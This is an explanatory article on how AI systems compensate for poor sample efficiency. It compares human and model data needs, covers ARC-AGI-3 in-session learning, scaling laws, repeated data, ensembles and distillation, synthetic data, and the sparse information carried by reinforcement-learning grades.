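# How AI systems can make up for poor sample efficiency: generated training environments, extra compute and shared experience

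## What sample efficiency is and how far AI trails people

Sample efficiency measures how well a learner performs after a given amount of real data or interaction. A sample is one unit of that experience, such as a word of text, a move in a game or a marked exam answer. If two players reach the same strength at chess, one after 500 games and the other after 50,000, the first is a hundred times more sample-efficient.

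By this measure, people do far better than AI systems in training. Current systems write software, draft contracts and prove theorems, but they reached that level by training on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. Researchers disagree about how large the gap is and how much of it comes from the learning methods. The gap matters most where examples are scarce or slow to collect, such as when a robot handles unfamiliar objects or a system has to learn the unwritten habits of one office.

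### What counts as a sample

The number of samples in a stretch of experience depends on the unit. Twenty hours of driving lessons is twenty samples if the unit is an hour, or about two million if it is a frame of video at thirty frames a second. For language models the usual unit is the token, which is a word or piece of a word. For game-playing programs it is the environment step, meaning one action and the change that follows it.

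For systems that learn by trial and error, the natural unit is often the graded attempt, and the choice of unit makes a large difference. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers long tasks on which a model may write more than a million tokens before it gets a single pass or fail grade. That grade carries at most one bit of information, so the model receives less than one bit per million tokens it writes. A thousand such attempts amount to more than a billion tokens.

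A comparison of sample efficiency has to hold both the unit and the level of performance fixed. If learner A needs n_A(p) samples to reach performance p and learner B needs n_B(p), the gap at that level is the ratio n_A(p) / n_B(p). This ratio can vary widely from one level to another. It also depends on when the counting starts, which accounts for much of the disagreement about how people and machines compare.

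Sample efficiency differs from compute efficiency, which is performance for a given amount of calculation, and from speed, which concerns elapsed time. A program that plays ten million games of Go over a weekend is fast, and on cheap hardware it may be economical, but a student who got as good in two thousand games would be far more sample-efficient. Only real experience counts as samples. A learner that replays old games or imagines new ones uses more compute but no more samples.

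### Learning in training and learning within a session

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts and every copy of the model shares. In pretraining, the stage that uses most of the text, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of writing. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm changes the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable.

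Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. Developers give the model a task, such as fixing a bug. The model makes one complete attempt, called a rollout, in an environment that determines which actions it can take and what effects they have. A grader, which can be a program or another model, scores the rollout. The training software then changes the model's weights to make highly scored behaviour more likely, and the process repeats. If every rollout fails, there is no success to reinforce, so the model needs some chance of succeeding before RL can help. Developers often raise that chance by first training the model on examples from human experts.

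In-context learning does not change a model's weights. A model that has just read the manual for an unfamiliar programming library can often use the library in its next answer. But what it learned is only in the text of the session, and is lost when the session ends unless someone saves that text.

Sample efficiency can refer to how much experience it takes to train a skill into a model's weights, or to how much a trained model needs within a session to cope with something new. These amounts are very different, and most of the well-known comparisons with people concern training.

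### The size of the gap

Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, compares how much language people and AI models learn from. A person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 210 million words over eighteen years of sixteen-hour days. Patel puts the total at about 200 million tokens. Developers train frontier models, the most capable of their time, on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls the difference close to a millionfold, which fits the upper part of that range. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human figure, and 200 trillion is a million times.

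Patel's second example is driving, which a teenager can learn with about 20 hours of practice. He gives no total for the self-driving companies, but public mileage figures provide a rough estimate. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its driving software switched on, and Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours for Tesla and 7 million for Waymo, or roughly 17 million times and 330,000 times the teenager's practice time.

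Patel accepts that the teenager also has sixteen years of physical experience before the first lesson, but estimates that the companies have at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data even when those years are included. Sixteen years is about 93,000 waking hours. Tesla's mileage represents about 3,600 times as many hours, in line with his estimate. Waymo's represents only about 70 times as many, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. These figures are rough because the miles a fleet drives are not the same as the data its makers train on.

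All of these numbers are for the data developers used, and nobody has shown that they needed all of it. A company that can easily get another trillion tokens of cheap web text has had little reason to find out how well it could manage without them. The ratios are therefore better evidence of how the industry trains its models than of how little data its methods could work with.

### Whether the comparison is fair

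A teenager learning to drive already knows that objects still exist when they are hidden, that heavy things are slow to stop, and that other people have intentions. A network that starts from random weights has none of this knowledge and has to learn to see while it learns to drive. In statistics, a learner's prior is what it assumes before it sees the data. A good prior narrows the possibilities, so a learner can need only a few examples instead of millions. On this view, twenty hours of practice are enough for the teenager because they start with a good prior, which comes partly from evolution and partly from childhood.

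Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested how much such knowledge helps. They built a simple platform game in which the player must collect a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They then redrew it in several versions that hid one familiar cue or another but kept the same underlying structure and shortest route to the door. They recruited 120 people online for each version, told them nothing about the goal and let them play only once.

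| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with textured space, but no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
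| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual object cues masked together | 20 | 40 |

The assumption that anything that stands out from its background is worth visiting mattered more to players than knowing what a key is for. When every object cue was removed, their movements looked almost random. So many people gave up that the experimenters raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and many of those who took part said they could finish only by memorising the course.

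Dubey and colleagues used an RL program as the control. The full game was too hard for the programs of the time, so they used a smaller one. People finished it in just under a minute with about 3,000 key inputs, while the program, which had a built-in bonus for curiosity, needed about 4 million. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to the program, since it had never relied on such knowledge. It slowed down only when similar things no longer looked similar, which nearly doubled the number of steps it took. The experimenters attribute this to an assumption about visual similarity built into its type of network.

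The experiment is good evidence that priors account for a large part of human speed, roughly a factor of eleven here. But a gap remains. At about 3,000 inputs a minute, twenty minutes of play is some 60,000 inputs, well under a fiftieth of what the program needed on an easier game. The remaining gap is hard to interpret because the players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left and that games have goals. When the experimenters also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could hardly finish the game themselves, even though they had played hundreds of rounds of an earlier version.

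Another objection to the usual comparison is that it counts a child's words but leaves out everything the child sees, hears and touches. Patel's own estimate with the senses included is tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which cuts the gap with a frontier model to about a thousandfold. The gap disappears under other ways of counting, such as comparing raw data. At a common estimate of ten million bits a second from the retina, a twelve-year-old has taken in about 250 terabytes through the eyes, while 40 trillion tokens of text, stored at two bytes each, take up 80 terabytes. But raw bits are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because most of what the eye sends at any moment repeats what it sent a moment before.

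Patel has a stronger argument than disputing the number of bits. People who are blind or deaf from birth miss much of this sensory data but are as intelligent as anyone else, except on tasks that directly require the missing sense. If the volume of sensory data made people intelligent, losing so much of it should make them less so. He also says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language, but this point is weaker because he gives no count and signed conversation is also language. His main point holds, but it only counts against the quantity of sensory data as an explanation. A blind child still moves through a world of solid objects and other people, and may build much the same priors from touch and sound.

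Patel rejects the claim that evolution did the pretraining, arguing that the genome is too small. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2 per cent codes for proteins, while the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. At two bits for each of three billion base pairs, the genome is nearer 0.75 gigabytes, and the smaller figure strengthens his case. Evolution cannot have stored anything like a trained model's weights in it. He suggests that evolution could have supplied a good set-up for learning, including the goals that the brain learns to pursue.

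That concession matters because a useful prior can be very short. "Go and look at whatever stands out" takes up almost no room in a genome, yet it made a difference of several minutes to players in the masked games. The genome is too small to hold a large body of inherited knowledge, but we don't know how much of human efficiency comes from a few well-chosen inherited biases, which engineers might be able to copy.

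The gap in sample efficiency is hardest to explain away when an educated adult is compared with a model that has finished pretraining. The model has already trained on trillions of tokens, so human evolution and childhood learning don't explain why it still needs so much more data to learn a new skill. An educated adult can learn another programming language without a hundred professors. Patel writes that a model needs at least hundreds of human experts for each further skill, to produce worked examples and marking schemes for jobs as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, whereas a common RL method has the model produce hundreds to thousands of rollouts for each task.

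Even here, the evidence is about what companies buy, and they are buying reliability across millions of customers as well as basic competence. A cleaner test would give the machine the same background as a person, through years of video, books and virtual worlds, and then thirty hours in a real car. Nobody has yet shown a general-purpose learning method that passes this test. Priors and uncounted data probably explain most of the more extreme ratios, but a substantial gap in training remains after allowing for them.

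### Learning within a session: ARC-AGI-3

The comparison with people changes when a trained model has to learn something new without any change to its weights. The clearest measurements come from the benchmark introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a set of small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trial and error. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols. Ten members of the public attempted each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed the first time they saw them.

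The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a typical successful human needed *h* actions to complete a level and the AI needed *a*, the level scores min(1.15, *h*/*a*)². Later levels count more than early ones. An AI that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1 per cent for that level, and one that takes twice as many as the human gets 25 per cent. A total of 50 per cent therefore does not mean that the AI solved half the games.

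The benchmark counts only actions that affect the game, not reasoning of any length, which *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes as "zero-cost internal computation". It is therefore close to a pure test of sample efficiency, with each action as a sample, and does not measure compute efficiency.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 per cent. By 24 July Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's scores had tripled with no change to the model itself. The settings let it keep its earlier reasoning from move to move and compress a long history when space ran short.

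ARC Prize now publishes results for two setups. The standard one is identical for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write down. The adapted one, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores as of early December:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
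|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | none given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard column is for comparing models with each other, but the adapted column is arguably fairer for comparing them with people, since a human player does not forget the reasoning behind the last move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has the most detailed figures, for a slightly earlier model. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. Its notes show that it learned by writing down the rules it had inferred, the position of each control and the steps still to take, in a compact algebra of its own. The testers found that once a frontier model grasps how a game works, it generally needs about as few actions as a person. They had expected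 machines to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games.

A system can be more sample-efficient than people and still cost much more. GPT-6 Astra's best run, which scored 99.9 per cent, cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize had paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

Smaller systems can learn this way too. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reports a score of 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the accompanying competition. The system used an openly available model and ran on a single graphics card in nine hours. Its agents save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files, and no weights change on the test games. But Frieder built the system for this benchmark, so its score is weaker evidence about general-purpose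 models than the scores in the table.

These results have limits as a comparison with human learning. The games are small and deterministic, with fixed goals, and the ARC Prize Foundation warns that they lack the complexity of the real world. The comparison also depends on how much earlier learning is counted. The foundation believes that frontier models had already seen many puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks during training. It noticed that Gemini 3 used those puzzles' colour code in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it. The foundation deliberately made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones to make such preparation harder. Even so, whatever a model learns in a few dozen moves builds on trillions of tokens of earlier training, much as the teenager's driving builds on sixteen years of childhood.

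Learning something quickly within a session does not by itself store a lasting skill in a model's weights. Training one into the weights still takes far more data or practice than a person needs. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt has pointed to three ways to reach high performance despite this. Developers can generate many environments for a model to practise in when real tasks run short. They can use large amounts of compute on the data or feedback they have. They can also train a model in a skill once, run many copies of it, and pool the copies' experience so that all of them learn from it.

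## Using more compute on the same data

A developer with a fixed supply of text and unlimited compute can train a larger model, go over the text many times, train several models on it and combine them, or have a model write new text based on the old. This situation is becoming more realistic. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), web text grows by about 3 per cent a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold.

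### How much data a larger model can save

Researchers usually judge pretraining by the model's loss on text it has not trained on. At each position, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. A loss of 3.4 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among thirty equally likely tokens.

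A scaling law predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the best-known one in 2022 to more than 400 training runs, and it takes its name from Chinchilla, the model they went on to build:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinite model and infinite data, because text is never fully predictable. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from too small a model, and B/D^b is that from too little data. The constants A, B, E, a and b come from fitting the formula to the runs.

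Because the two terms are separate, extra weights can make up for missing data only until A/N^a has shrunk to nothing. To see how much data that saves, start from a compute-optimal model, which has the lowest loss possible for its training compute. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a fixed amount of compute fixes the product ND. Raising N by 1 per cent then means cutting D by 1 per cent, which lowers the size term by a per cent of its value and raises the data term by b per cent of its value. At the optimum these two changes cancel:

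a · A/N^a = b · B/D^b

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and the total loss above E is (1 + b/a) · B/D^b. An infinitely large model has no size term. It reaches the same loss on a smaller amount of data D′ when B/D′^b equals that total, which gives

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the published values, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the ratio is about 8.5. It doesn't depend on A, B, E or the amount of data, so the formula gives the same saving for a toy model as for a frontier one.

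The published constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting software had stopped too early. Their values, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, reduce the saving to about 7.1.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses this argument, with the saving rounded to ten, against the idea that AI systems will become as sample-efficient as people once they are as large as brains. He puts the brain at 100 trillion synapses and a frontier model at roughly 5 trillion weights. If one synapse is worth one weight, the brain is twenty times larger. By the formula, a compute-optimal model made twenty times larger could reach the same loss using a fifth to a quarter of the data, which would close very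 little of the gap with people.

His starting point matters, because developers train many smaller models on far more data than is compute-optimal, to make them cheap to run. Kim and colleagues mention 2,000 tokens per weight, where the optimum is about 20. With the refitted constants, an infinitely large model could cut the data needed from that point by a factor of about 180, but a model of the ordinary optimal size would be enough to cut it by a factor of about 25. The largest models are probably close to the optimum, since 100 trillion tokens for 5 trillion weights is 20 tokens per weight.

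The more serious limitation is that the formula describes only one way of training. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it assuming that a model passes over its data once, with the usual training settings. The formula bounds how much increasing model size alone can help under those conditions, but it doesn't cover other uses of compute.

Its separate terms also fit badly when data is scarce. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion weights, on 100 to 400 million tokens, and tuned the settings for each combination. If the Chinchilla formula were right, adding a given amount of data would lower the loss equally at every size. In their runs it helped large models more, as one would expect, since a small model has no room for what the extra data could teach it. They propose a law that puts size and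 data inside the same bracket:

L = E + (A/N^r + B/U^(r/(1+a)))^(a/r)

U is the number of unique tokens, and r sets how sharply the loss switches from being limited by size to being limited by data. Xu and colleagues fitted their law and Chinchilla's to the smaller datasets, then used each to predict the losses at 400 million tokens. The typical error was 0.006 for their law and 0.031 for Chinchilla's. *Skaling* (2026) also couples size and data, and on one large set of runs its errors in extrapolating to bigger models were about a third of Chinchilla's. Patel's exact factor is therefore in doubt, but his conclusion about size still holds. Even with infinite N, the loss in Xu's formula depends on U, so the saving is finite.

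### Repeating the data

The simplest way to use more compute is to train on the same text again. Each pass through the text is called an epoch. Most large language models up to 2023 had trained for a single epoch, and some researchers advised against repeating any data. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues tested the effect of repetition in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), using more than 400 models of up to 9 billion weights. In one comparison, a model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than a model of the same size trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens.

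They summarised the falling value of repetition in a formula for the effective amount of data:

D_eff = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. With that value, four passes over the same text are worth one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and sixteen passes are worth one pass over about 10.5 times as much. However many passes the model makes, they are never worth more than one pass over 16 times as much fresh text.

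Even this is optimistic for an ordinary training recipe. With enough repetition, a model starts to overfit, memorising details of its training text that don't recur elsewhere, and its loss on new text rises. The formula cannot represent that rise, and Kim and colleagues point out that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted it without most of the runs that overfitted.

### Regularisation and ensembles

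Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go on 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. Their baseline already used larger models than usual and repeated the data, with the number of passes tuned for each model size. The loss soon stopped improving. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, and the best loss was 3.75.

The first remedy was regularisation, which means methods that discourage overfitting. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, so a weight stays large only if the data keeps pushing it away from zero. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, often by copying an older recipe. They found that the best value was 0.8 for their smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest, about thirty times the usual setting. With this change, larger models were better again, up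 to 1.4 billion weights, which is 140 times as many as the Chinchilla recipe would use for so little text. A curve fitted to the results levels off at a loss of 3.43, the predicted loss for an infinitely large model.

They then tried ensembles, which are groups of models whose predictions are averaged. The models train separately on the same text, each with a different random starting point and document order. Three models of 300 million weights each did better together than the projected limit for a single model of any size. One explanation, from earlier theoretical work by Allen-Zhu and Li, is that data often contains several patterns that would each be enough for a good prediction. A single network tends to learn one of them, and which one it learns varies between networks. This fits their finding that the best members for a large ensemble are slightly overfitted, with twice the passes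 over the text and half the weight decay that would be best for a model on its own.

Kim and colleagues project a loss of 3.17 as both the number of models and their size go to infinity, and they estimate that the baseline would need 5.17 times as much data to match it. That estimate comes from fitting curves to the limits of other curves. For the largest ensemble they actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion weights, the factor was 3.75, and for the best single model it was 2.09.

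Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one of them, but distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's output, avoids most of that compute. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-weight models generate text without a prompt, then trained a new 300-million-weight model on a mixture of this text and the original. The ensemble had a loss of 3.32, and the best single model of that size had a loss of 3.57. The new model reached 3.36, keeping 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement at an eighth of its size.

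Distillation helped even when the teacher was a single model of the same size as the student. This is surprising because all the information about language in the teacher's text was already in the original 200 million tokens. Other researchers have found that models get worse when they train on model-generated text. Kim and colleagues avoided this by keeping the real text in the mixture. They suggest that the student combines what the teacher learned with what it learns from its own random starting point, and so acts like a small ensemble.

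The gains carried over to three sets of multiple-choice questions, where the best ensemble beat the best unregularised model by 9 per cent on average. Kim and colleagues also tried a more practical case, teaching mathematics to an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, with 4 billion tokens from a specialised collection. Eight copies, trained over several passes and combined, averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests. A single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with the collection's standard settings scored 39.2 per cent. Kim and colleagues call this a 17.5-fold saving in data, but some of it comes from better settings. Smaller training batches alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent, and the larger run did not get the same tuning.

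### The NanoGPT Slowrun

In February 2026 the research group Q Labs started an open contest on the question. *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) limits entrants to 100 million tokens of web text and ranks entries by loss, with almost no limit on compute in the main track. On 19 March Q Labs announced that an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion weights each, 18 billion in total, had matched a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens.

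Entrants kept improving on this. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, report the best result so far and also publish the curve that turns a loss into an equivalent amount of data. It gives the lowest loss that a simple reference recipe reaches on anything from 100 million to 2 billion tokens. Reading the contest's earlier results off the same curve shows where the saving came from:

| Date in 2026 | Main change | Loss | Data saving |
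|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One large model, many passes, strong regularisation | 3.402 | 3.9× |
| 27 February | Eight such models averaged | 3.264 | 5.2× |
| 5 March | Better network design, longer training | 3.166 | 6.9× |
| 7 March | Each model also learns from the one before | 3.126 | 8.0× |
| 19 March | Larger models that reuse some of their layers | 3.045 | 10.1× |
| 23 April | More models, with further changes to design and training | 3.001 | 12.1× |
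| June | Many snapshots from five long runs | 2.987 | 12.9× |

The tenfold figure is twice Kim and colleagues' result, but the two are measured against different baselines. Kim and colleagues' baseline already made repeated passes over its data, while the Slowrun's reference recipe is plain. Repetition and regularisation had cut the data needed by almost a factor of four before anyone in the contest averaged two models.

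Reusing layers means sending each token through the same block of the network several times before the final layers, so the model does more calculation without having more weights to fit. The June entry also builds its ensemble differently. Mandal and colleagues raise and lower the learning rate, the size of each weight update, in regular cycles. The model settles into a different solution in each cycle, and they save a snapshot each time. They also train each snapshot to match the probabilities that the previous one gives to every possible next token, which provides more information than the single token that actually followed. They choose how much each snapshot counts by testing combinations on a small held-out text. The method matched a 256-pass ensemble after about 56 passes.

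Returns are still falling, as going from 256 passes to 960 raised the saving only from 12 to 12.9. Mandal and colleagues also give a figure of 16 based on accuracy in three question sets, but this is less reliable, because the reference recipe scores the same 64.3 per cent with 1 billion tokens as with 1.2 billion. When accuracy changes so little with more data, a small difference in accuracy produces a large difference in the estimated saving.

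Saving data this way takes a lot of compute. April's record took 68 hours on 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Q Labs says one pass over the data with a small model takes 30 seconds, apparently on eight H100s, so the record used roughly 30,000 times as much compute.

### Models that fill in gaps

An ordinary language model predicts text from left to right. A diffusion language model hides a random share of the tokens in a passage and learns to fill them in, so it gets a different exercise each time it sees the same passage. This should help when text is scarce, and *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that diffusion models gain more from repeated data than left-to-right models.

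Xu and colleagues showed that most of this advantage came from training the left-to-right model with too little weight decay. With the usual weight decay of 0.1 and 100 million tokens, their diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60, against 3.88 for the left-to-right model. With much stronger weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, so the original gap disappeared. The left-to-right model's small lead means little, because the diffusion figure is only an upper limit on the diffusion model's true loss.

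Hiding tokens still has some value. Xu and colleagues trained left-to-right models on both a clean and a partly masked copy of each passage, which lowered the loss at every model size, and by most in the larger models. They estimate that adding the masked copies helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much data. They also report a 10-point gain on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but the comparison model scored 45 per cent, worse than guessing.

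### Making new data from old

Compute can also turn a fixed collection of text into a larger one. In 2025, Yang and colleagues introduced a method for this called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. They search the collection for pairs of documents on related subjects, then train a model to write the second document of a pair given the first. They then run this model over the whole collection and add its output to the training text.

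The idea is that ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so it misses what related documents have in common. To write a plausible companion to an article, a model has to identify what the article is about and then express it in another form. The model that writes the companions is trained only on the collection, so it doesn't draw on a stronger model's knowledge, although Yang and colleagues did use an outside model to find the pairs of related documents.

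They tested models of 3 and 6 billion weights in runs of up to a trillion tokens. The method beat simple repetition, and recovered up to about 60 per cent of the gain in question-answering that came from having 20 times more unique text. The first extra documents help much more than the last, so recovering 60 per cent of the gain is not the same as saving 60 per cent of the data. If the gain followed the data term of the Chinchilla formula, 60 per cent of it would match the gain from having about four times as much unique text.

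Another approach uses data with no language in it. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) use a grid of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. At every step, a rule changes each cell according to its neighbours. The rule is a small neural network with random weights, and every sequence has a new one. They discard sequences that a standard file-compression program can shrink to less than half their size, because these are too predictable. They then convert the remaining grids to tokens and train a language model to predict what comes next, which it can do only by working out the hidden rule from earlier steps.

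After 164 million tokens of these grids, the model moved on to normal pretraining. Across web text, mathematics and code, its final perplexity (the loss expressed as a number of equally likely choices) was 4 to 6 per cent lower than that of a model without the extra stage, and it reached that model's final level with 1.3 to 1.6 times fewer tokens. The grids worked better as a first stage than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. Most of the benefit was in the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate each token to earlier ones.

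This gives a model a prior using few resources. The grids teach the model to look for the rule behind a sequence, though nothing about the world, and this makes later learning from real text somewhat faster. The effect on reasoning is small so far. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share that a model solved at least once in 32 tries rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent.

### Whether the savings hold at larger scales

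The largest savings come from the smallest experiments. The Slowrun uses 100 million tokens, and Q Labs calls its behaviour at larger scales "an open empirical question". Kim and colleagues repeated their main comparison at 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. The fitted curves for their recipes fell at almost the same rate, which suggests the fivefold saving would hold with more data. But 10 trillion tokens, the low end for a frontier model, is about 6,000 times the largest amount they tested.

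The evidence is stronger for smaller savings in data. Muennighoff and colleagues tested four passes on tens of billions of tokens, and Yang and colleagues worked with up to a trillion. Lee and colleagues trained on as many as 98 billion tokens and found that the grids helped more as the model and the data grew together. At the frontier, compute may be a tighter limit than data. A developer that already uses most of a year's compute on one pass can make four passes over a smaller collection, but can't get the thousands of times more compute that the Slowrun records needed.

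Multiplying the best Slowrun result by the gains from masking, cellular automata and synthetic documents would give about a hundredfold reduction in the data needed. Nobody has combined all of these methods, and their gains would surely overlap, so this estimate is very generous. It still falls short of the gap in sample efficiency between AI systems and humans, which is about a thousandfold even counting a person's sensory experience as data.

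The Slowrun's 100 million tokens are about as much language as a child has heard and read by the age of nine at Patel's rate, so its models can be compared with a child given the same amount of text. The best entry, with all its passes and snapshots, answers 49 per cent of the questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of primary and lower-secondary school science. Guessing would score 25 per cent. Extra compute has not yet given a model trained on this much text a child's command of language and everyday facts, although the child has also learned from sight and touch.

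## Using more compute when feedback is scarce

In pretraining, the text gives a model the right answer at every token, but in reinforcement learning the model may write thousands of tokens and get back a single grade. Developers can compensate by running many more attempts, or by using extra computation to help the model learn more from each grade.

### How little a grade reveals

The information in a grade depends on how predictable the grade was. If a model passes a task with probability p, a pass-or-fail grade carries on average

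H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The maximum is 1 bit, when the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 2 per cent the average is only 0.14 bits, because a fail was almost certain anyway. Patel, in *bits per sample*, contrasts this with seeing the right answer, which carries −log₂ p bits. At 2 per cent that is 5.6 bits, forty times as much, and the gap widens as the pass rate falls. Trial and error therefore provides the least information when a model has the most to learn.

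Grades also take more computation to produce. In an analysis for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord estimates that each token of pretraining text provides at most 16 bits of information, and about 3 bits once a model predicts text well. A model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before it is graded gets at most one bit from the grade, or 0.0001 bits per token, which is about 30,000 times less than the 3 bits from pretraining. For tasks that take a million tokens, it gets about 3 million times less.

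These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. Ord cautions that a model may not absorb all the available information, and that some bits are more useful than others. For example, a grade always concerns the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is useless to most people.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) uses this point to explain why RL works so well in practice. Ten updates to the weights are often enough for a strong gain. If each update uses 512 rollouts, the grades total at most 5,120 bits, about as much as a hundred words of plain text. According to the essay, so few bits can be enough because they all concern success at the task, whereas next-token prediction spreads its many bits over every detail of every sentence. By the same reasoning, a few bits can adjust a model that is already close to solving a task, but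 they aren't enough to teach a model a language from scratch.

Ord suspects that the drawback will be a loss of breadth. Pretraining on broad data gave models abilities that nobody had planned, and he expects fewer such surprises from RL on chosen tasks. He presents this as a hypothesis, and the bound on bits doesn't prove it.

### Sampling until something succeeds

The simplest way to get more signal is to run more rollouts. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used RL method, the model attempts the same task several times and the software compares the results. An attempt with reward r_i gets the advantage

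A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

where the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Training then makes every token of the attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the pass rate is 2 per cent and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If one rollout in a group of 64 passes, the mean is 1/64 and the standard deviation is 0.124. The pass gets an advantage of 7.9 and each of the 63 fails gets −0.13. If all 64 fail or all 64 pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

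If each rollout has a 2 per cent chance of passing, the chance of at least one pass among n rollouts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or 28 per cent for a group of 16 and 73 per cent for a group of 64. Four separate groups of 16 also have a 73 per cent chance of producing at least one pass, so the chance of getting a signal depends on the total number of attempts. The signal is crude, because a successful rollout may include several wrong turns, and GRPO reinforces them along with the good steps. Only further successes that lack those wrong turns can average them out.

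Developers therefore look for tasks that are neither too hard nor too easy. Barber and Denain interviewed people at AI labs and at companies that build training tasks for them. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model passes about 70 per cent of the time. Nvidia used a stricter filter in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), its recipe for training a model to write olympiad proofs. It kept only the 9,597 problems that the model solved in one, two or three of four attempts.

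A grade carries at least 0.8 bits of information when the true pass rate is between 25 and 75 per cent, nearly six times as much as when it is 2 per cent. A problem with a 2 per cent pass rate has only an 8 per cent chance of producing a success in four attempts, so the filter discards most such problems. This makes the remaining grades more informative, but the model has the most to learn from the discarded problems.

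### Search as a source of better targets

DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and it got far more training signal from each game than the final result. Its network suggested moves and estimated who would win. Before each move, a search tried out hundreds of continuations, spending longer on the promising ones, and counted how often it had explored each move. These counts were a better guide than the network's first suggestion, so the network was trained to match them as well as to predict the final result. The improved network then guided later searches. A game of eighty moves gave the network eighty detailed targets in addition to the result.

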